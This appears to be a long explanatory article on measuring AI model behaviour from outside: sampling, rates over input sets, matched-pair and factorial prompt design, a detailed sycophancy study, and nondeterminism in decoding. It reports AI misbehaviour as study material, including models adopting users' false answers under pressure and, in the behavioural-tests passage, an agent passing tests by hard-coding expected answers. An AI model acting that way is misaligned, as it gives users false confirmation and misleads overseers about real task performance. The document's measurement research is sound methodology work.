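# Measuring AI behaviour from outside: fixed prompts, forced choices and adaptive tests

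## What it means to measure a model's behaviour from outside

In black-box behavioural measurement, a researcher gives an AI model chosen inputs and records its responses, without looking at its internal workings. From the responses, the researcher infers an ability, such as finding a bug in a program, or a tendency, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. Developers test their models this way before release. Outside evaluators often have no other option. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on third-party assessment of AI companies, describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations.

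Most of the models studied are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many now run as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a code editor over many steps. Researchers call the ability or tendency they want to measure the construct. The term comes from psychology, as does much of the method.

### One trial

The basic unit is the trial, which is one presentation of a stimulus and the model's response to it. The stimulus is everything the model receives, including the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), the conversation so far, any tool output and the user's message. Suppose a researcher wants to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On one trial, the researcher sends a message in which a user claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for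 confirmation. A person, a program or another model then scores the reply 1 if it endorses the claim and 0 if it does not.

There is more to record when testing agents. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a trial from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A scorer who reads only the closing message therefore doesn't measure the outcome. The guide also points out that a test of an agent covers the model and its surrounding software together, so the score applies to the whole system under test, which includes the model and the settings, instructions and tools it runs with.

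A language model may respond differently to the same prompt on different occasions. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. The software then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to these models, describes the two usual settings: a "temperature" parameter, which controls how varied the draws are, and greedy decoding, which removes the variation by always taking the most probable token. But if a product draws tokens at random, a researcher who tests it with greedy decoding sees only one of the many replies that users would get.

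A model's response is a draw from a probability distribution, so a single output shows whether a behaviour occurred but not how likely it was. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define *p*(*x*) as the probability that an output sampled for input *x* shows the behaviour. They found many queries for which *p*(*x*) was below 0.01 but not zero, including attempts to extract dangerous instructions that the model refused nearly every time. If *p*(*x*) is 0.01 for such a prompt, someone who samples it ten times will see only refusals about 90% of the time.

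### What the box hides

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the usual scale of access, which follows the literature on security and software testing. Black-box access lets a tester design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. White-box access also gives the tester the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access falls between the two.

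Text and tool calls clearly count as behaviour measured from outside, but two other kinds of output are borderline. One is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, which some providers display. The other is the probabilities of individual tokens, which some providers return. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts the chain of thought as something black-box evaluators sometimes get, but classes token probabilities as grey-box. With token probabilities, Jones and colleagues could compute the chance of one specific harmful sentence in a single pass through the model, where sampling would have taken thousands of trials. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words, so the chance of one sentence may be a poor guide to the chance of a useful answer.

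Casper and colleagues think black-box testing is too weak to support a rigorous audit on its own, and their reasons apply to any measurement from outside. There are far too many possible inputs to cover, so testers rely on hunches about which ones matter, and those hunches bias the results. Testers also can't examine the system's parts separately, so when a request fails, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter in front of it. But black-box testing directly records the behaviour users encounter, and it can be used on models whose weights no outsider will ever see. It requires stimulus control, which means that the researcher knows the whole input, chooses it and can present it again. Long conversations and stored memories weaken that control.

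### A rate belongs to a set of inputs

Nobody wants to know about a single prompt about the Great Wall. The researcher wants a rate, and a rate needs a set of inputs to be a rate over. Write *D* for that set, together with how often each input occurs in it. The quantity to estimate is then

R(*D*) = the average of *p*(*x*) over inputs *x* drawn from *D*.

This is the prevalence of the behaviour in *D*. Chance affects both which inputs the researcher picks and which response the model gives. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore splits the score on each question into a mean for that question and a random remainder.

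The measured rate of a behaviour depends heavily on *D*. Suppose a behaviour occurs on 30% of hard prompts and 1% of easy ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a rate of 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 1% = 15.5%. If only 2% of prompts in real traffic are hard, users meet the behaviour at a rate of 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.6%. Both figures are correct for the same model, though the first is nearly ten times the second. A headline such as "the model does this 15.5% of the time" is therefore incomplete without the mix of prompts used in the test.

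Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting the harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is supposed to be attacking, and how) and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

Even the ranking of two models can depend on which prompts are used to compare them. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes a case where a new model does at least as well as an old one on every shared mix of routine and difficult tasks, but looks worse when each model is tested on the prompts its own users send. In an invented example, the old model fails on 2% of routine tasks and 30% of difficult ones, and the new model on 1% and 25%. If people trust the new model with harder work, so that 20% of its tasks are difficult compared with 5% of the old model's,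 the new model fails 5.8% of the time overall and the old one 3.4%. The right comparison depends on the decision being made, and someone choosing a model for a fixed workload should use the shared mix.

The choice of *D* also determines how widely a result applies. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark is one selection from that population, and two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions without differing clearly on the population. NIST asks evaluators to say which accuracy they are estimating, but many do not.

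An average can also hide how the risk is spread across prompts. A prevalence of 1% may mean that every prompt has a 1% chance of triggering the behaviour, or that one prompt in a hundred triggers it every time. These are different problems for a developer, because in the second case a user can escape the behaviour by avoiding the bad prompts, while an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly.

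### Finding a cause and finding a frequency

Researchers run trials to learn what causes a behaviour and how often it happens. These two purposes favour conflicting choices of inputs.

To find a cause, the researcher changes one feature of a stimulus, holds the rest fixed and looks for a change in *p*(*x*). For example, the researcher might test whether the model agrees with the false claim more often when the user says she is a professor. It helps if the stimuli do not resemble everyday traffic, because the comparison works best when the behaviour is neither very rare nor universal. If a feature doubles the rate from 20% to 40%, detecting the change takes about 80 trials of each version, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions (at 5% significance and 80% power). Detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% takes more than 23,000 trials of each.

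To measure how often a behaviour occurs, evaluators have to test the model on inputs in the same proportions as it receives in use. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) observe that developers' usual safety tests draw on "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", prompts picked because they are likely to make the model fail. These prompts are useful for stress-testing because they expose failures that ordinary traffic would almost never produce, but they have little value for estimating how often users will meet those failures.

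Researchers can combine the two kinds of set, within limits. In the example above, 1,000 prompts drawn at random from traffic would include about 20 hard ones, far too few to estimate the 30% rate on hard prompts precisely. The half-and-half test has 500, and a researcher who knows that hard prompts make up 2% of traffic can reweight its results to recover the 1.6% overall rate. This works only if the hard prompts in the test resemble the ones users send, which is probably not true of prompts written by a researcher who was trying to cause trouble.

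### Ability and tendency

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a system's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. It may be able to find the most productive allocation but still produce a worse one because it tends to favour one gender or age group.

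Abilities and tendencies call for different tests. To test for an ability, the researcher wants to see the system at its best, and a single genuine success shows that the ability is there. To measure a tendency, the researcher must give trials where the behaviour doesn't occur as much weight as those where it does. Two measures from Anthropic illustrate the difference. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. The first figure is useful for judging whether the agent can do the task, and the second for judging whether it will work every time.

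Ability and tendency also differ in that more ability never hurts performance, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system that prefers red things to blue and has to pick the pot with more money in it. With $100 in the red pot and $101 in the blue, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. With $200 in the blue pot, only a strong preference would. A test full of close calls therefore makes the bias look severe, and a test full of lopsided ones hides it, so a plain average score depends on the mix of questions. They also point out that failure on a difficult question may reflect a lack of ability rather than the tendency, so their own datasets use easy questions.

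Measuring a model from outside can show a "tendency" only in the sense of a systematic pattern of response. Ye and colleagues use psychological terms for such patterns without claiming that a psychological state underlies them, and the measurements do not require one.

### From psychophysics to agents

In 1860, Gustav Fechner set out psychophysics, which related the physical intensity of a stimulus to the strength of the sensation it produced. Later in the century, Wilhelm Wundt made the experimental study of mental processes a discipline, and Francis Galton introduced mental tests and questionnaires to compare individuals. In the twentieth century, B. F. Skinner and other behaviourists restricted themselves to external stimuli and observable responses, much as a black-box tester has to. Ye and colleagues trace the testing of AI with psychological instruments to a 1964 program by Thomas Evans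 that solved parts of intelligence tests.

Language models are in some ways easier to test than people. A person remembers earlier trials, gets bored and guesses what the experimenter is after. A model without stored memory starts each trial afresh, so a researcher can give it the same prompt a thousand times, though it may still infer that it is being tested. But a provider can change the model behind an interface without telling anyone, so a researcher who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different model under the same name.

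Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, draw on this history to argue that performance scores are not enough for agents, because two agents can reach the same result by different routes. For example, both may get buggy code to pass its tests, one by repairing the underlying fault and the other by writing in the answers the tests expect. If two agents score equally on a metric but differ in some property, the metric does not identify that property. A behavioural test adds a second measurement on which the agents do differ, taken from their actions or from their responses to a changed environment.

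The paper's scenarios are made up, so they show that scores can hide such differences but not how often this happens. Some evidence comes from real systems. Cherep and colleagues cite work on robot locomotion in which simple controllers that ignore their sensors were competitive with learned ones on the usual benchmarks, and kept working under sensor noise that sharply degraded the learned ones. In their own experiments with altered shopping websites, agents reacted far more strongly than human users to prices, ratings and nudges.

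Cherep and colleagues argue that we cannot rely on adding metrics to reveal the hidden difference, because we can only add a metric for a property we have already noticed and worked out how to measure. They see finding such properties as the job of behavioural tests. This seems right, but behavioural tests have a similar limit, since two agents may agree on every test anyone has run and differ on the next one. Advocates of interpretability, who study a model's internal computations, would say that this is why someone has to look inside the model. Cherep and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, and they take from behaviourism the lesson that attending only to inputs and outputs limits understanding.

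As in the study of animals, failing to detect a capacity in a model does not show that it is absent. Researchers once thought other primates were poor at recognising faces, but they had tested them mostly on human faces. Tests of AI agents are often at fault too. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many trials, the task is most likely broken.

A test that finds no harmful output still provides evidence of a lower harm rate. Kaur calculates that if 520 independent prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of nearly 14, while the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of 1.3.

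## Writing the prompts: matched pairs, factorial designs and controls

To show what causes a behaviour, a researcher has to write prompts that rule out other plausible explanations. The usual steps are to define the construct, list the rival explanations, write matched pairs, cross the features that may interact, add control conditions, vary the order of presentation and keep some items unpublished. Listing the rival explanations comes before writing the pairs because the researcher needs the list to decide what each pair should hold fixed.

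### The construct and its rivals

A definition is good enough when two people can apply it to the same reply and agree. "Telling users what they want to hear" fails that test because it leaves open whether a reply that apologises, sympathises and then disagrees is sycophantic. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) judge only a reply's final answer, not its tone, and count the reply as adoption if that answer endorses the position the user has been pushing.

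*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) defines a related construct, goal displacement, in which a model comforts the user instead of helping them. For example, someone who has just lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first, and the model offers sympathy but no practical steps. Raters score a reply by ignoring the purely supportive sentences and judging whether the rest answers the question.

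To test whether goal displacement is distinct from sycophancy, Ariel and Laban wrote requests on the same topics in four versions, combining a simple or complex task with low or high social pressure. High pressure raised the sycophancy rate by 66.3 percentage points on simple tasks and 48.8 on complex ones, but it raised goal displacement by only 2.5 points on simple tasks and not at all on complex ones. This is good evidence that the two constructs differ. But displacement never rose above 7.5% in this experiment, so a modest effect of pressure would have been hard to detect.

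Other rival explanations come from the wording of the prompts. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares how models treat requests to organise politically and requests to act alone. Requests to organise could easily be longer, and a model might react to the length, so the researchers matched 108 pairs to an average difference of zero words. A difference of half a character was still statistically significant because the lengths varied so little. The researchers sensibly judged the balance by the size of the difference instead.

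*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which reruns classic psychology experiments on language-model agents, is partly affected by this problem. Some of its agents received a one-sentence personality, such as high or low agreeableness, and the wording overlaps with several of the outcomes. If an agent told to be agreeable goes along with a group, it may only be following its instructions. The paper acknowledges this and describes a planned rerun with different wording.

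### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two prompts that are identical except for the feature under study. In the Great Wall example, the user might be a professor of astronomy in one version and a professor of music in the other. Leaving the sentence about her job out of the second version would make a worse pair, because the two prompts would then also differ in length and in whether the user mentions herself.

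Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made comparisons of this kind part of CheckList, a framework for testing models that process language. They wrote it before chatbots were common, for models that did narrower jobs such as labelling a review as positive or negative. CheckList has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of short, simple examples with known answers, all aimed at one skill. It might check whether a model labels "The food was not good" as negative.
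- An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as a place name or a typing error, and checks that the output stays the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output a known way. Adding a complaint to a review, for instance, should not make the label more positive.

*Beyond Accuracy* points out that invariance and directional tests do not need correct answers, because they compare two outputs. This makes them well suited to measuring tendencies, which often have no correct answer. In one user study, the team behind a commercial sentiment model found new bugs with CheckList, even though it had already tested the model extensively. In another, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

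*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's methods of altering inputs for use with large language models. When a model writes free text, its output varies from one trial to the next, so a single mismatch between two replies does not show that it has failed an invariance test, and the researcher has to compare rates across trials. It is also less obvious which changes to the input should not affect the output. A typing error should not affect a model's opinion of a restaurant, but a user's claim to be an astronomer is arguably some evidence about what is visible from the Moon.

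### Crossing the features

Matched pairs vary one feature at a time, which can mislead if the effect of one feature depends on another. A model might defer to professors on technical questions but ignore their titles on other questions. A factorial design can detect this because it tests every combination of the features' levels. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* varies whether a request involves collective or solo action, whether the action supports or opposes a government, and whether the request concerns China, a foreign country or no particular place. That gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, so the study can separate a model's reaction to organising from its reaction to criticism.

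*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* uses the same method to test whether a model that conforms is repeating what it has read about the Asch conformity experiment. In that experiment, people give a plainly wrong answer about the length of a line because everyone else in the room does. The study varies whether the prompt names the experiment and, separately, whether the task uses the textbook material or an invented equivalent, such as matching strings of symbols. Conformity probably comes from memory if it appears only with the name or the textbook lines, but it is much harder to explain that way if it persists without either.

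Factorial designs grow quickly. With 15 optional components in a prompt, each present or absent, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible prompts. *TCARD* (2026), a statistical paper on designs that need fewer prompts, limits each prompt to exactly three of the 15 components, which leaves 455 possible prompts, and then tests a carefully chosen 21. But 21 results are too few to estimate how each of the 105 possible pairs of components interacts. A reduced design is therefore useful for finding the few components that matter most, which the researcher can then test in every combination.

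### Controls, order and unpublished items

A control condition is one where the behaviour should not appear. Ariel and Laban's main benchmark has 130 scenarios designed to provoke goal displacement. In each, the user faces an obstacle that makes the obvious answer wrong, and some also include signs of distress. Another 65 scenarios are controls with neither feature. Across 18 models, displacement occurred in only 0.7% of replies to the controls, while the worst model showed it in 37.7% of replies to the provoking scenarios. If the control rate had been 20%, the cause would probably have been the scoring or some general habit of the models, and the provoking features would have explained much less.

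Order also needs a control, because models may favour an option for its place in a list, as the section on forced choices explains. Counterbalancing varies the order so that no option benefits from its position. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) offered models ten therapeutic approaches to each clinical case. Ten options can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways, but the study needed only ten orders, arranged in a Williams Latin square. Each option in such a square appears once in every position and comes directly after every other option exactly once. Each model saw the same ten orders three times for each of 15 cases, a total of 450 runs per model. Without such precautions the bias can be large, as the pilot data in *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) illustrate.

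Published test items may end up in the training data of later models, so a high score may reflect familiarity with the test. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did better on ARC-AGI-2, a well-known set of grid puzzles, than their results on a simple counting task would predict. Yet all three failed a closely related task with only four objects. Adaptation to the benchmark's format would explain this, but the study has not yet tested this by changing the format.

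Researchers can guard against this by holding back some items and comparing scores on the published and unpublished ones, but many do not. Ariel and Laban released all 230 scenarios and plan no hidden set, which lets anyone check their work but makes low scores from future models harder to trust. Researchers can avoid this trade-off by using a program to generate items, publishing one batch and producing a new one for each new model.

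### An example: eight models under pressure

Yang and colleagues combined most of these steps in one study. They assembled 200 questions, each with a target, the wrong answer or debatable position that a simulated user pushes. Every conversation has four turns. The first contains only the question, and in the next three the user pushes the target more directly each time, beginning with "Hmm, I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X." The user's lines are the same whatever the model replies.

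There are 13 pressure conditions. In one, the user only repeats the claim. In the other 12, each push starts with an extra sentence, called the lead. Eight leads use fallacies, such as claiming expertise, saying that everyone else agrees or insisting that the model already conceded. The other four express emotions such as joy or despair. The rest of the message is identical across conditions, so any difference between them must come from the lead. Most leads have three wordings, spread across the questions, so that the result doesn't depend on a single phrase.

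The researchers tested eight current models with their reasoning switched off and ran two of them again at maximum reasoning, for a total of ten configurations. Crossing 200 questions with 13 conditions and ten configurations gives 26,000 conversations and 104,000 replies, of which they collected and graded 103,939.

The most careful matched pairs are in Yang and colleagues' logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes a row of houses and gives clues about who lives where. Yang and colleagues suspected that models give in when the user's claim is hard to check, so they measured that difficulty as the smallest number of clues needed to contradict the claim. They then wrote a shallow and a deep question for each puzzle. In one puzzle with five clues, the shallow question asks for the Swede's colour and the user pushes red, which a single clue rules out. The deep question asks for the Dane's pet and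 the user pushes dog, which takes four clues together to rule out. Both questions come with the same list of clues, so the puzzle's length and content cannot explain a difference in how often models give in.

Deep questions are harder to answer as well as harder to check, so either difficulty could explain why a model adopts a user's false answer. To separate the two, the study uses systems of linear equations, which can be very hard to solve but are quick to check, since substituting a proposed solution will usually expose an error. With its reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna solved none of these systems on the first turn, yet it endorsed the user's false solution at the last turn in only 1.2% of conversations. This supports the idea that the difficulty of checking matters more than the difficulty of solving. The support is limited, however, because the model endorsed the false solution at some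 point in 27.6% of conversations, though it later withdrew it in most of them.

The main measure excludes every conversation where the model endorsed the target on the first turn, before any pressure. Otherwise, a model that had already recommended a warm bath would be counted as giving in when the user turned out to want one. The exclusion matters most for personal choices and deep puzzles, removing about 16% of conversations in each.

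But it doesn't remove every coincidence. Yang and colleagues ran no condition where the user asks again without naming an answer, so a model that guesses afresh each time could still match the target by luck. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the effect, because adoption was highest on the largest puzzles, where a random guess is least likely to match the target.

### What a single score would have hidden

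Adoption varied greatly with the kind of question. The table gives Yang and colleagues' final-turn results for the eight models with reasoning off.

| Kind of question | Example, with the answer pushed | Adoption, all models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored fact | Capital of France (Lyon) | 1.3% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
| Shallow puzzle | The Swede's colour (red) | 6.4% | 0.0% to 20.0% |
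| Linear equations | Four to eight unknowns (every value slightly off) | 6.4% | 0.0% to 15.0% |
| Deep puzzle | The Dane's pet (dog) | 29.7% | 10.5% to 57.8% |
| Unknowable quantity | Stars in a little-studied galaxy (exactly 49 billion) | 8.0% | 0.0% to 35.6% |
| Contested policy | Abortion (legal in nearly all cases) | 13.1% | 0.4% to 51.4% |
| Personal choice | Warm bath or slow walk (bath) | 77.0% | 38.6% to 99.5% |

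To compare the influence of the different factors, the researchers fitted a logistic regression. It predicts the probability of adoption from the kind of question (the "task region"), the model family, the type of pressure and the interactions between them. They measured how well it fits with McFadden's R²:

R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model ÷ log-likelihood of a model that predicts the same rate everywhere)

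The full regression reached 0.523. Removing task region and its interactions lowered this by 0.485, removing model family lowered it by 0.139, and removing pressure tactic lowered it by only 0.009. These drops add up to more than 0.523 because removing either factor in an interaction also removes the interaction. The three factors ranked in the same order whichever of the two judge models scored the replies.

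These numbers depend on the questions in the set. Yang and colleagues chose questions as different as the capital of France and how to spend an evening, so task region could explain much of the variation in adoption. In a study made up entirely of personal choices, it would explain none. Still, the finding shows that a single sycophancy score per model can mislead. Overall adoption was 13.2%, and a user who relied on that figure would trust the models too little on simple facts and far too much on personal decisions.

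A single score would also have hidden differences between models, because which one is more sycophantic depends on the type of question. Gemini-3-Flash adopted the user's view on only 2.3% of contested policies, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on more than half. But Gemini-3-Flash also accepted 35.6% of the made-up quantities and endorsed nearly every personal choice.

A single score also would not show why a model gave in. Yang and colleagues distinguish a flip, where the model abandons an answer it can reach, from deference, where it follows the user on a problem it cannot solve. For each question in each conversation, they looked at the model's first-turn answers in the other 12 conditions. They counted the question as solvable for that model if at least 80% of those answers were correct, and as unsolvable if at most 20% were. Because the conversation under study is left out, a lucky or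 unlucky answer in it does not affect how its question is classified.

On deep puzzles, models flipped in 3.5% of conversations and deferred in 35.5%. When a model gave the right answer to a puzzle it usually got wrong, it abandoned that answer 38.6% of the time. So most of what looks like eagerness to please on hard puzzles seems to happen because the model has no firm answer to defend. Deference may not always be a fault, since a person who can't check a claim may reasonably give some weight to someone who sounds sure, but a user who is wrong gets false confirmation in either case.

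All these results come from scripted users and models without a system prompt. A scripted user keeps pushing whatever the model says, while a real one may stop the first time the model agrees, or come back with an actual argument. A sentence such as "I feel hopeless about this" also conveys little of the emotional context of a natural conversation. Leaving out the system prompt makes it easier to compare the models themselves, but companies deploy them with instructions, tools and sometimes memory, any of which could raise or lower the rates.

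### Does the user's wording matter?

The tiny effect of pressure tactic seems to conflict with another study, *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026). Huang, Fu and Ren took existing collections of personal dilemmas and opinions and presented each item in eight wordings. One wording is neutral, and another tells the model to judge independently. The other six express confidence, doubt or distress, mention that other people agree or disagree, or ask for reassurance. They tested nine open-weight models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, on single messages.

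Huang and colleagues' sensitivity score measures how often a model's verdict on one item changes between wordings. Eight wordings make 28 pairs, and the score is the share of pairs where one reply is sycophantic and the other is not. If *m* of the eight replies are sycophantic, the score is *m*(8 − *m*)/28, which ranges from 0 to about 0.57. The score can't distinguish a model that always flatters the user from one that never does, because both get 0, as they acknowledge. It also counts random variation as sensitivity to wording, so a model that answered at random would average 0.5.

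The changes from the neutral wording are more informative. In a check on part of the data, asking for reassurance made models 22.4 percentage points more likely to agree with statements based on unsupported assumptions and 15.3 points more likely to side with people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. Both effects remained when the researchers rephrased the request. Expressing distress changed these rates by only −0.8 and +5.2 points, a weaker effect than the paper's summary implies by listing emotional pressure among the cues that often increase sycophancy.

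I think the two studies are compatible, because they use different baselines. Huang and colleagues compare a request for reassurance with a neutral prompt. Yang and colleagues compare different kinds of pressure with plain repetition, which is already pressure. In every one of their conditions, the user says which answer she favours, and the third push asks the model to confirm it. The cue that had the largest effect in SyPS is therefore present in all of Yang and colleagues' conditions. Their timing data fit this explanation, since 84% of the final adoptions first appeared right after the first push. Revealing the desired answer seems to have a large effect, to which the accompanying argument or emotion adds little.

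The 0.009 somewhat understates the variation even among kinds of pressure, because the regression groups the 13 conditions into three classes. Adoption ranged from 9.1% when the user claimed that disagreement meant not caring to 17.4% when she said that everyone else agreed, with plain repetition at 15.0%. Some fallacies made models slightly more compliant and others made them less compliant, and grouping them partly cancels out these effects. The studies also used different questions and models, and nobody has yet tested both sets of wordings on the same questions and models.

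### When the format hides the ability

Yang and colleagues could separate flips from deference because they knew which puzzles each model could solve. But a test can also make a model look less able than it is. Developmental psychologists call difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested "task demands". For example, a young child may fail a reasoning test because she did not understand the question.

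Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea to 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. To test knowledge of grammar, they asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical. They also checked, without asking the question, which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. In other tests, they compared having the model write out an answer with checking which of the given answers it assigned the highest probability.

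Models generally scored better with the less demanding method. The gap tended to be wider for smaller models, and it narrowed significantly with size in three of the four areas Hu and Frank tested. The exception was a set of riddles with a tempting wrong answer that the larger models strongly preferred. They also tested one model at several stages of its training and found that its abilities showed up earlier with the less demanding methods. A researcher who used only the harder format might therefore mistake the size at which models can cope with the test for the size at which they gain the ability.

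Those models had no training in following instructions and are small by current standards, but the problem persists. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first found that additional training made models 3.0 percentage points worse at commonsense questions, in all 12 versions tested. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions but told the models to reply with only a letter, the further-trained models scored 1.7 points better than the original, and the researchers withdrew the claim. But on logic questions, the letter-only format lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing, presumably because the model needed room to work through the problem.

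Switching off a model's reasoning is also a task demand, and it affects how we should interpret the sycophancy results. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 24.4% of the deep puzzles on the first turn and adopted the user's wrong answer in 12.5% of eligible conversations. At maximum reasoning, it solved 98.1% and never adopted the wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 5's adoption rate on the same puzzles fell from 19.2% to zero. On personal choices, where there is nothing to solve, GPT-5.6-Luna still endorsed the user's preference about 90% of the time.

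## Running the trials, scoring the replies and estimating the error

A researcher has to fix several settings before the first trial and report them afterwards, including reasoning effort, which changed the sycophancy results so much. The field has no settled list of these settings. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied a draft guide in early 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) gives a checklist that covers many of the settings below.

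| Setting | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version name, provider and dates of the trials | Providers update models without notice |
| System prompt | The full text, or the fact that there was none | Standing instructions can raise or lower a tendency |
| Tools | Each tool, and the software that runs the agent | The score belongs to the whole system under test |
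| Temperature | The value, even if it was the default | It changes how much replies vary |
| Reasoning effort | The level, and any limit on length | A low limit can cut off the answer |
| Context | Whether each trial began a new conversation | Earlier replies become part of the input |
| Order | The order of items in a shared conversation, and of any answer options | Both can change the response |
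| Repeats | The number per stimulus, and the rule for stopping | One reply does not show a rate |

Researchers should send trials through a provider's programming interface (API) rather than its chat website. The website may not let them choose the model version or temperature, and Lin warns that it may add memories or custom instructions to the input. Some research software also saves replies and returns the saved copy when a prompt is repeated, so a hundred repeats may contain only one real trial. Lin suggests turning this feature off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Turning it off is better, because an identifier makes every stimulus slightly different.

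Each trial should normally start a new conversation. In *MacBehaviour*, a paper on software for such experiments, Duan, Li and Cai (2024) tested whether models infer a made-up person's gender from the sound of the name. English speakers tend to continue a sentence about "Corla" with "she" and one about "Corlak" with "he". When GPT-3.5 saw many names in one conversation, it used feminine pronouns for 64% of names like Corla and 34% of those like Corlak. With a new conversation for each name, the figures were 68% and 8%, so the gap doubled. Duan and colleagues also moved the instructions from the opening message into each trial, so the new conversations may not explain the whole difference. A single long conversation still makes sense for copying a human experiment exactly or studying the influence of earlier trials.

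### Why temperature zero does not remove variation

A model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, because the token probabilities can differ slightly between runs. Temperature zero amounts to greedy decoding, which means the model picks the most probable token at each step. Many researchers run each prompt only once at this setting, assuming the reply would be the same every time.

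The differences begin with rounding, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the total of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. Even 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 can give slightly different totals in different orders. A model computes a huge number of such sums for every token, and their order depends partly on how many requests the server is processing at once. Providers group requests from different customers into batches, which grow and shrink with demand. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab trace much of the variation users see to these changing batches. The same batch may produce the same numbers every time, but customers cannot choose which batch their requests join. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's finding that batching also causes variation on servers without graphics chips.

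Small differences in probability can change a reply when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another. The first reply continued with "know" and the second with "have", and from then on each run was continuing a different text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this variation is significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those near 0 or 1. Replies are therefore likely to be least repeatable where the model has no strong preference, and these are often the replies a test of tendencies is meant to study.

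Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points, probably because changes on individual problems mostly cancel out in a larger set. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all the variation, but commercial API customers usually can't choose the precision.

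Greedy decoding shows only one of the replies that users might get, so even perfect repeatability would not be enough. Repeatability also would not protect against an unannounced model update, which Lin considers the greatest threat to reproducibility. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs at a non-zero temperature, with error bars, when resources allow.

### From replies to scores

A program can score replies whose answers take a predictable form, such as a letter or a number. Duan and colleagues used one that searched each sentence for "he", "she" and related pronouns. Such a program needs a rule for replies that contain both masculine and feminine pronouns or neither, and the researcher should write the rule before seeing the results. Reading a random sample of replies beside their scores is a quick way to find mistakes.

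A poor scoring rule can produce an effect that isn't there. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) gave models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in five wordings. One wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it broke off early. Across the other four wordings, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Including the fifth wording and marking its cut-off replies as wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

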